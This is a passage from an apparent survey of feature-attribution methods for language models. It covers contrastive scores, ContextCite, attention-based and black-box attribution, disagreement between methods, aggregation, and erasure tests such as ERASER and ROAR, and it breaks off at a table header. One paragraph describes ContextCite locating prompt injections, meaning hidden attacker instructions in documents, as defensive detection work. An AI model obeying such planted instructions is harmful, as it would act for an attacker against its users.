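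They therefore explain the difference between the token $t$ that the model produced and a named alternative $f$:

$$F = z_t - z_f = \log \frac{p_t}{p_f}$$

The two expressions are equal because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. Suppose that erasing each word lowers the logits by these invented amounts, where a negative number means that the logit rises:

| Erased word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
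|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| "stop" | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 | 1.5 |

"From" has the highest score when "barking" is scored alone, but it supports all three verbs equally, so it cancels out in both comparisons. "Dog" explains the choice of "barking" over "crying", and "stop" explains the choice of "barking" over "walking". Yin and Neubig's real scores highlight the same two words.

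They also tested the method on sentences in which a known word determines which continuation is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". For GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked such words higher than ordinary scores did, especially when the word was far from the prediction. Ordinary scores didn't always beat random ones. The higher rankings are evidence of faithfulness only if the models follow the grammatical rule. They probably do, but they could use another cue.

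In a user study, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, the contrastive version raised their accuracy from 48.3% to 52.3%, so the practical benefit was small.

The user also has to choose the alternative from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Yin and Neubig calculated scores for 10,000 alternatives and grouped those with similar explanations. When the predicted word was "he", for example, female pronouns formed a group. A user could try one alternative from each group to see which decisions depend on which words.

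### Comparing token scores across six models

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, compares each prompt token with everything that could have stood in its place. The score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(R \mid P)}{\sum_v b(v)\, p(R \mid P \text{ with } v \text{ at position } i)}$$

where $b(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ fills the gap, given the rest of the prompt. A model that writes text only predicts forwards, so the method obtains $b(v)$ from Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of $v$ after the preceding text by the probability of the following text if $v$ is there, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A score of 0.7 means that the actual token makes the response about twice as likely as the average substitute does. A negative score means that the average substitute would make the response more likely.

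The paper compares this score with five other methods on seven prompts and six language models, which range from GPT-2 (137 million parameters) to Qwen3-1.7B. The other methods are gradient times input, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, LIME, occlusion and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. The paper measures faithfulness in four ways. Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the target changes under random edits. NAOPC averages the fall in the target as the top-ranked tokens are removed one by one. Comprehensiveness tests whether the top tokens are necessary, and sufficiency tests whether they are enough.

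In most cases, the new score beat or came close to the best of the other methods. This is weak evidence that it is more faithful, because seven prompts are too few to rank six methods, and the largest model is very small by current standards. The deletion test also replaced tokens instead of removing them, which favours a score defined by replacement.

The paper also reports changing a prompt because of a negative score. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score in a prompt for Llama-3.2-1B, and the model's preferred substitute suggested the word "Sentence". Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. The score did not predict this improvement, because it only predicts how likely the original response would be.

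The method also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt has about three million versions with one token replaced. The paper suggests testing only the most likely substitutes, but scoring every token of a long document would still take very many runs.

### Scoring sentences with ContextCite

Long prompts are therefore usually scored in larger units, called sources, which can be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. One of the datasets in the ContextCite study uses Wikipedia articles with an average of 166 sentences and a maximum of 872. ContextCite scores them with a linear surrogate, as LIME does for words:

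1. Split the supplied text into sources, normally sentences.
2. Make 32 altered copies, deleting each source from each copy with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the probability $p$ of the original statement.
4. Convert each probability to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit.
5. Use lasso to fit a linear model that predicts these values from which sources are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

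Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every copy the same weight, so its scores describe what happens when about half of the text is missing. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences. So few are enough because most statements depend on only a few sources. If $k$ of $d$ sources matter, the number of copies needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, so with the same $k$, 1,000 sources need only about 1.5 times as many copies as 100. The researchers estimate that this takes 32 times as much computation as writing the response, but the same runs can explain any sentence in it.

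To measure accuracy, they randomly delete sources, add up the scores of those that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the statement's actual probability. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama 3 8B and 0.77 to 0.90 for Qwen3-32B on three datasets. These correlations are high, but the test deletes sources in much the same way as ContextCite does when it fits the scores. When the test removed only each method's top-ranked source, ContextCite's choice caused the largest drop in the statement's probability on all three datasets with Llama 3 8B. With both Qwen models, the choice of AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, caused the largest drop. ContextCite's correlations were also lower when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources, perhaps because a statement depends on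 many words and their effects are less independent.

A high score shows that a source influenced a statement, but not that the source supports the statement. A sentence that the model misreads should still get a high score. This makes ContextCite useful for finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. The hidden instruction had the highest score in more than 95% of cases. In one apparent failure, the attack was meant to stop the model from summarising an article about Tupper Lake, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise the article even without the attack, so the score was probably right.

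ContextCite can also credit sentences that repeat a fact, which leave-one-out misses. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the target is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. In ContextCite's random copies, the target averages 1 when the first sentence is present and 1/2 when it is absent, so each sentence scores about 1/2. But with five such sentences, each scores only about 1/16, so they could look unimportant. The researchers suggest leaving some altered copies out of the fit and checking whether the linear model predicts their targets.

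Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John.

### Cheaper methods and closed interfaces

ContextCite has to fit a new linear model for every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this with AT2, which learns how far to trust each attention head. If $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to source $i$ while the model writes the statement, the source's score is

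$$\sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

The researchers fit the coefficients $\theta_h$ once for each model, using random deletions on a set of training examples. AT2 can then score a new response from the attention weights alone. It did about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every response, with a fraction of the computation. A plain average of attention weights was much less reliable. In the ContextCite study, it did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. AT2 can also score the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer.

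*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* estimates all the leave-one-out scores together by partly masking many sources at once and using gradients to separate their effects. Halving the error takes roughly twice as many runs, whatever the length of the prompt. This guarantee holds only if the higher-order effects of partial masking shrink quickly. The researchers found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, but only on one prompt with 12 passages, in a test they describe as a proof of concept. For a prompt that short, testing every passage directly may be faster.

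AT2 and the sketching method both need access to the model's internals. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) needs only token log-probabilities, which some commercial interfaces provide, and works with a fixed number of calls. Bandit methods choose what to try next based on earlier results, so they can use more of the calls on sources that look important.

If an interface returns only text, even this is impossible. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a second network to recognise which responses go with which prompts. A third network learns to pick the prompt sentences that best match a given part of the response, and it needs no further calls to the original model. However, a prompt sentence can match the response without having influenced it. The paper describes the method as observational,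 not causal, so its scores are better used to choose which sentences to test.

### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and includes a sentence saying it is Canberra. Deleting the sentence will probably not change the answer, because the model learned the fact in training. The sentence then scores close to zero, whether or not the model used it.

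*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* studied this by fine-tuning three models on cybersecurity texts. Each test question came with six passages, three from those texts and three from texts not used in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, scores shifted lower for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure changes in the response's probability. Scores for TokenShapley, which uses hidden vectors, changed only slightly.

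The rankings changed too. The overlap between the rankings from before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six passages would average just over 0.3 on this measure, so the lowest results are close to chance. Fine-tuning may have changed which passages the models needed, but the rankings may also have been unstable to begin with.

The study treats a changed ranking as a failure because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. But if the model can now answer without the passage, a lower score correctly describes the effect of removing it. The score misleads only readers who take it to mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model did not read it. The scores also couldn't show which passages came from the fine-tuning texts, with accuracy close to the 50% expected by chance.

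A simple check is to ask the question without any passages. If the original answer is still about as likely, low scores are not evidence that the model ignored the text. Changing the answer in the passage to "Sydney" is a stronger test, because if the model's answer changes too, it must depend on the passage. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have read the false statement and rejected it.

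*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that such problems make removal tests unreliable for large language models. It mainly concerns explanations that models write about their own answers, but the argument also applies to importance scores. A model may ignore the input and rely on its own knowledge, and may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment word is removed. Altered prompts can also trigger refusals or other unusual behaviour. Even removing a comma can change an answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

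Some of these problems have practical solutions. Scoring a fixed response removes the randomness of sampling. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that numerical results still differ slightly between runs on graphics processors, and uses settings that prevent this. Because models can be sensitive to small edits, it helps to compare the effect of each deletion with that of a trivial change, such as removing a comma. ContextCite's high correlations are also evidence that deleting sentences usually has regular effects, since a simple sum could not predict those effects if the model reacted erratically to every edit.

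The objection about memory partly supports removal tests. If removing every sentiment word leaves a prediction unchanged, an explanation that it depended on those words is wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. But the test can't show what the model did with the words when they were present.

Refusals are harder to rule out because they can be as regular as any other effect. Deleting a sentence that explains why a request is legitimate could make the model refuse, which would give the sentence a high score even if it contributed nothing to the content of the answer. Researchers can check for this by reading new answers that the model writes to some of the altered prompts.

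## How far the methods disagree, and why

Most of the methods described so far can score the same sentence, so users can run several and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, and 22 of them almost always did this. Twenty-one had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

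### Measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods score the restaurant review as follows, with ranks that ignore the sign:

| Word | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| cold | 0.30 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| soup | 0.10 | 3 | −0.40 | 2 |
| was | 0.05 | 4 | 0.02 | 6 |
| and | 0.03 | 5 | 0.03 | 5 |
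| The | 0.01 | 6 | 0.05 | 4 |

Four of the measures use only the top $k$ words, here the top three, while the others use the whole ranking. The table also includes Kendall's τ, which many studies of text use.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-k overlap) | Top words that both lists share | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top words with the same sign | 2/3 |
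| Rank agreement | Shared top words in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top words with the same sign and position | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of words in the same order | 11/15 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n^3-n)$, where $d$ is the difference in a word's ranks | 0.71 |
| Kendall's τ | Share of pairs in the same order minus share in the opposite order | 0.47 |

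Two attributions can show perfect agreement on one measure and one-third agreement on another, so an agreement score means little unless the study names the measure it used.

### Results for text

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to an LSTM that sorts news by topic with 91% accuracy. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. Plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of these words. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's Spearman correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4.

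Two random lists of 11 words from a text of 44 would share a quarter of their words on average, and would have the same word in a given position only about 2% of the time. An overlap of 61% is therefore well above chance, and a rank agreement just under 0.1, though low, is also above chance.

Methods may also agree more when they score larger units. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when scoring large regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels. Scores for whole sentences might likewise agree better than scores for tokens, although the two image comparisons involved different methods.

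Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found much less agreement in a transformer than in an LSTM. They explained 500 examples from each of five datasets, for three separately trained copies of each model. Their methods included two approximations of Shapley values. Grad-SHAP uses gradients at random points between a baseline and the input, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. For attention, they used raw weights in the Bi-LSTM and rollout in DistilBERT. These are some of the average values of τ:

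| Methods compared | Bi-LSTM, film reviews | DistilBERT, film reviews | Bi-LSTM, entailment | DistilBERT, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
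| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

If no words tie, two methods with a τ of 0.87 put 93% of word pairs in the same order. With a τ of 0.05, they agree on 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The fall from 0.87 to 0.05 for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients may be due more to DeepLIFT than to transformers in general. Sarpong and Commey point out that the mathematical result linking the two methods does not automatically extend to transformers.

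Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods, because those methods don't agree with each other either. This argument works well for DistilBERT but less well for the Bi-LSTM on film-review sentences, where the other methods all had a τ of at least 0.44 with one another and attention was the exception.

Correlations over whole rankings can also understate agreement. In one film-review sentence, almost every method highlighted "technically", but the average τ was 0.01, because τ weights the order of two unimportant words as heavily as the order of the top two. Neely and colleagues suggest asking people whether an explanation fits their intuition, which would test its plausibility but not its faithfulness.

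Which methods agree also varies with the task. For summaries of news articles, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found the highest Spearman correlation between attention and DeepLIFT, at 0.64, and a correlation of only 0.1 between attention and LIME. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares top tokens with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists combined. This index is stricter than feature agreement, since two lists of ten tokens that share five score 0.33 on it and 0.5 on feature agreement.

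In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from two newer text-generating models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They trained a small network to edit the hidden vector at each token so that the model would respond to one prompt as if it had received another. They then scored the edits with integrated gradients and compared the scores with the effect of removing each edit.

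The median Spearman correlation was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when each edit was scored by its size. These results look better than Neely's, but each correlation covered five edits with very high scores and five random ones, and telling an extreme edit from an ordinary one is easier than ranking similar edits. The scores were also for changes to hidden vectors, so they provide little evidence about input words.

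### How people choose between explanations

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers conflicting explanations of a model's predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. When a conflict involved KernelSHAP, participants chose it 67% of the time, compared with 7% for gradient times input. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned intuition. One participant noticed that gradient times input highlighted only age and race, and thought this might reflect biased data.

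Fourteen participants had encountered conflicts between explanation methods in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two suggested measures such as faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people.

### Two words and five methods

Conflicting scores can all be correct. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when two words are present and 0 when they are absent. In one model either word is enough to produce an output of 1, and in another the output requires both:

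$$f_{\text{either}} = a + b - ab, \qquad f_{\text{both}} = ab$$

The input contains both words and the baseline contains neither, so each model's output rises from 0 to 1. These scores are for the first word, and the second word's are the same.

| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $1 - 1 = 0$ | $1 - 0 = 1$ |
| Gradient | $1 - b = 0$ | $b = 1$ |
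| Integrated gradients | $\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1/2$ | $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$ |
| Shapley value | $(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2$ | $(0 + 1)/2 = 1/2$ |
| Unweighted linear fit | $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ | $1/2 - 0 = 1/2$ |

The linear fit gives all four versions of the text equal weight. Its coefficient for a word is the average output with that word minus the average output without it.

Leave-one-out gives the effect of deleting one word, while integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the total rise of 1 among the inputs. A score of 0 from one method and 1/2 from another are therefore both correct, because the methods measure different things.

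The agreement in the table is more worrying than the disagreement, because three methods give 1/2 in both columns although the models follow opposite logic. A developer who wants to prevent the output has to remove both words from the first model's input but only one from the second's, and these scores don't show that difference. The linear fit has a different constant term for each model, 1/4 and −1/4, but a heat map doesn't show it. An interaction score distinguishes the models, since it is −1 for the first and 1 for the second.

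### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of such conflicts. They show that eight methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the real model $f$ near an input $x$. Each method makes random changes $\xi$ to the input and looks for the linear model with the lowest average loss:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

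The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning the changes they consider, and in whether $g$ has to match the model's outputs or its gradients.

| Method | Changes to the input | What $g$ matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise, in the limit of zero size | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a chosen size | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Random noise of a chosen size | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Scaling the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
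| Integrated gradients | Scaling the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Leave-one-out | Removing one feature at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Removing random sets, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Removing random sets, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

Integrated gradients fits the framework because it uses the mean gradient between the baseline and the input, and the mean is the single number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of gradients. The framework does not cover DeepLIFT.

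Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate a linear explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between $f$ and the closest linear model. For $f_{\text{both}}$, the leave-one-out scores correspond to $g = a + b - 1$, which is exact for the full text and when one word is missing, but gives −1 instead of 0 for the empty text. The unweighted fit, $g = a/2 + b/2 - 1/4$, is wrong by 1/4 for all four versions of the text. Which explanation is better depends on which versions the user cares about.

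If $f$ is linear, one explanation can be right everywhere under the theorem, but the methods can still return different numbers. Gradients give each feature's weight, while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the weight times the feature's value. Han and colleagues found the same division in a neural network that predicted life expectancy from national statistics. Gradients and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed a second group.

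Each group also did best in tests that resembled its own neighbourhood. Gradients and SmoothGrad were better at identifying unimportant features when the test added noise, and the other group was better when the test set features to zero. A test can therefore favour a method just because both change the input in the same way, which also helps to explain why tests of faithfulness disagree.

For text, Han and colleagues would rule out continuous noise because words are discrete. They recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or leave-one-out when each feature is either present or absent. None of the eight methods covers the more natural case of replacing one word with another, but Harbecke and Alt's version of leave-one-out does.

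### Tracing a disagreement to its source

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, lists five choices that can make methods disagree:

- the value function, which defines what the model does when features are absent
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of random changes
- the conservation rule for passing scores back through the layers

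Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the two methods share the value function, baseline, path and distribution of changes. They propose this procedure:

1. Check that both methods explain the same target and score the same units.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples or steps.
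4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks find no mismatch.

The procedure would catch many false alarms, such as a comparison between scores for a logit and scores for a probability, but the principle behind it seems too strict. With the same target and removal operator, a word's leave-one-out score minus its Shapley value is −1/2 when either of two words is enough and 1/2 when both are necessary. For two words, this gap is always half their interaction, so it shows whether they duplicate or depend on each other. A more useful rule might be to change one choice at a time and see what the difference shows about the model.

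Even a single method can give different scores when its settings change. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to $f_{\text{both}}$ with a baseline that already contains the first word. The scores change from 1/2 each to 0 and 1, because only the second word differs from the baseline. They also cite a study in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most scores. Smaller choices also affect the scores. For example, Aghababaei and colleagues keep special tokens such as separators unchanged in their baselines, which forces those tokens to score zero.

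Random sampling also causes disagreement. If Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients use the same single baseline, they estimate the same quantity, but Grad-SHAP estimates it from randomly chosen points. Neely and colleagues apparently used the padding token as the baseline for both, yet the τ between the two methods was only 0.50 for DistilBERT on film reviews. Sampling noise and numerical error probably explain much of this disagreement, and may have lowered other correlations in the study too.

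Comparing two methods therefore also requires checking how much each method's results vary between runs. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a Llama model's uncertainty about its answers, repeats its calculations with different random seeds and reference texts, and requires the 20 highest-ranked tokens to overlap by at least 75% on average. If a method only just met this standard, a 70% overlap with a different method would be barely lower than the overlap between its own runs.

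Retraining changes the model as well as the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares the attention scores of neighbouring tokens across versions of a language model. The order of the scores was unstable for 14.5% of pairs after fine-tuning, and for 88% after random noise was added to every weight. The noise was about 20 times as large as the changes from fine-tuning, so the higher figure is weak evidence about ordinary retraining. The paper describes these results as preliminary. Both sets of scores may also be correct, even where they differ, because two versions of a model can rely on different words to produce the same answer.

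Finally, the methods have biases of their own. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that some methods systematically favour tokens in certain positions or of certain types. Tests with known cues can expose these biases.

### Averaging the methods or trusting the majority

*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposes averaging the scores, in the hope that the methods' errors will cancel out. Let $s_1, \dots, s_J$ be the scores from $J$ methods, $\bar{s}$ their mean and $t$ the true score. Then

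$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (s_j - t)^2 = (\bar{s} - t)^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (s_j - \bar{s})^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the methods. This offers little reassurance, because the equation holds for any value of $t$, including a wrong one, and compares the mean's error with the methods' average error rather than with the error of the best method.

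When either word alone is enough, the five methods in the earlier table give each word scores of 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, with a mean of 0.3. If the user wants to know what deleting one word will do, the correct score $t$ is 0. The mean's squared error is then 0.09, which is lower than the methods' average of 0.15 but higher than leave-one-out's error of 0. The averaged scores also don't divide the credit correctly, because they sum to 0.6 and the output rose by 1.

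*A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) uses the same argument and states its assumption that all the methods are equally good estimators. Averaging may still help defend against attacks, since an attacker who can distort one method's heat map may not be able to distort several at once.

A majority vote has a different weakness because its result depends on which methods are included. Three of the five methods give 1/2 when either word is enough. If we add gradient times input and SmoothGrad, which both give 0, the majority changes to 0 although the model is the same. Methods with a common design can also share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence, as Xie and Al-Moubayed's results on GPT-2 suggested.

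Averaging scores across methods can also hide conflicts over signs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of scores $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, which average to zero even though the feature is important according to every method. The paper instead proposes averaging the methods' rankings and penalising features whose signs conflict, on the grounds that such conflicts are a symptom of instability. But signs can conflict without instability. In "not good", for example, "good" has a negative leave-one-out score and a positive Shapley value, and both are exact.

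A more defensible approach is to decide what the combined scores should predict. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) weights each method to improve a stated measure, such as infidelity for a given set of changes to the input. But once those changes are chosen, averaging may be unnecessary, because Sarpong and Commey describe a least-squares formula that directly finds the scores with the lowest infidelity.

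Another option is to report only the results on which all the methods agree. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does this for several equally good models instead of several methods. In its example, the second-best of five models reverses the order of two features, and averaging hides this disagreement. The paper therefore ranks one feature above another only if all the good models do, and leaves the remaining pairs unordered. Applied to explanation methods, this rule would avoid false precision, but it would keep any mistake that all the methods shared.

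Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead, training networks on tabular data to predict accurately and to give similar scores under plain gradients and integrated gradients. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96% between these two methods, and from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the training objective. Accuracy fell as agreement was given more weight, though it stayed above a linear model's.

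Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect that this training makes a network more nearly linear. If so, the extra agreement reflects better explanations, because one number per feature describes a nearly linear model more accurately. But the training produces a different model, so an auditor can't use it to decide which explanation of the original model to believe.

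## Testing scores by removing or keeping the top words

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that their scores are right, so researchers also test the scores by erasure. They remove the words a method ranked highest, or keep only those words, and measure how the prediction changes. Both tests are easy to run, but their results depend on how the model handles incomplete text.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

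DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave these tests their standard form. Let $F$ be the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of top-ranked words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(R \text{ alone})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means the words are closer to being sufficient.

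Suppose a classifier gives "The soup was cold and awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and a method ranks "awful" and "cold" highest. If the probability is 0.55 without those two words, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If it is 0.91 for "cold awful" alone, sufficiency is 0.04. Another method might rank "soup" and "was" highest. If the probability is 0.94 without them and 0.52 with only them, comprehensiveness is 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.43, both much worse.

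Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, so they can disagree. In the review of the awful soup and dreadful bread, keeping only "awful" leaves the target at 1, so sufficiency is 0, which is ideal. Removing "awful" also leaves the target at 1, because "dreadful" remains, so comprehensiveness is 0, which is poor. The opposite happens when a model needs two words together and the explanation selects only one. Removing that word lowers the target from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 1, but keeping only that word also lowers the target to 0, so sufficiency is 1.

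The scores also depend on how many words count as top words. A rationale that contained the whole text would have a perfect sufficiency of 0. DeYoung and colleagues therefore set the number of top words to the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset. For methods that score every word, they also average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

These are some of the averaged results for a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM. The last row ranks the words at random.

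| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Entailment: comprehensiveness | Entailment: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The other rows should be read against the random row. On entailment, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.105, compared with 0.081 for random words, and attention did worse than random on sufficiency. On film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness.

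### Grading removal methods by removal

LIME did best on both measures in six of the seven datasets. This is partly expected, because LIME also removes words to calculate its scores. A word's leave-one-out score is exactly the comprehensiveness of a rationale containing only that word, if the test uses the same target and removal operator. No method can then choose a single word with higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out's top word.

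A good result is still useful to someone who wants to know what removing words will do, but it doesn't show that LIME describes the model's internal process better than a gradient does. The test would be more independent if researchers removed words one way to calculate the scores and another way to test them. They can also plant a cue in the training data, so that they know which word the model should rely on.

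### When the text itself is the problem

Removing the top words can also leave an input unlike the training data, such as "The soup was and". Working on image models, Hooker and colleagues observed in 2019 that this makes it hard to tell whether performance drops because of the lost information or because of this mismatch.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument incomplete. They reply that the cause of the drop is clear for a particular trained model, because the tester changed only the words. They object instead that the size of the drop depends on things an importance score shouldn't reflect.

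Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. If the test replaces the word with a mask token, the new input is always a single mask. The model was never trained on that input, so its output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. For example, two copies of the model might both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but give the mask 0.50 and 0.90. The comprehensiveness of "awful" would then be 0.45 for one copy and 0.05 for the other, although both had learned the same thing about the word. People expect a score to reflect what a model learned from its data, and Hase and colleagues call scores that violate this expectation "socially misaligned".

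One experiment compared how much different removal operators lower accuracy when 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens are removed at random. It used ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, trained on entailment and on film-review sentences. Replacing tokens with the mask token or blocking attention to them lowered accuracy the least. On film reviews, deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best operator did, and replacing them with zero vectors lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more.

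Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses was regularly more than ten points worse than the best operator. But accuracy can drop even when the filled-in sentences are familiar to the classifier. If a guess replaces "awful" with "great", the sentence is still normal but its correct label changes, and a classifier that predicts the new label is marked wrong. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar such substitutes are.

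### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a repair called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Train a model and rank the words in every example.
2. Mask the top 10% of words in every example.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
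4. Repeat with larger shares of the words, and compare the results with those for random masking.

Each new model is trained on masked texts, so masked inputs resemble its training data. If performance falls faster than with random masking, the method has found words that carry useful information.

The original version ranks the words only once, which causes a problem when a text is redundant. Take the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may rely on "great" and ignore "liked", so a faithful method will give "liked" a low score. But after the tester masks "great", the retrained model can learn to use "liked" and do just as well, which makes the method look unfaithful. Recursive ROAR ranks the words again with each new model, so "liked" should move to the top and be masked next. In an artificial problem with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same information, the recursive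 version exactly matched the result of the correct removal order, while the original version did worse.

Madsen and colleagues tested up to four methods on eight datasets. For each method, they measured the area between its performance curve and the curve for random masking. They expressed this as a percentage of the area for an ideal ranking, in which the first removal would eliminate all useful information. A method that scores 0 is no better than random masking.

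| Method | LSTM, full film reviews | RoBERTa, full film reviews | LSTM, entailment | RoBERTa, entailment |
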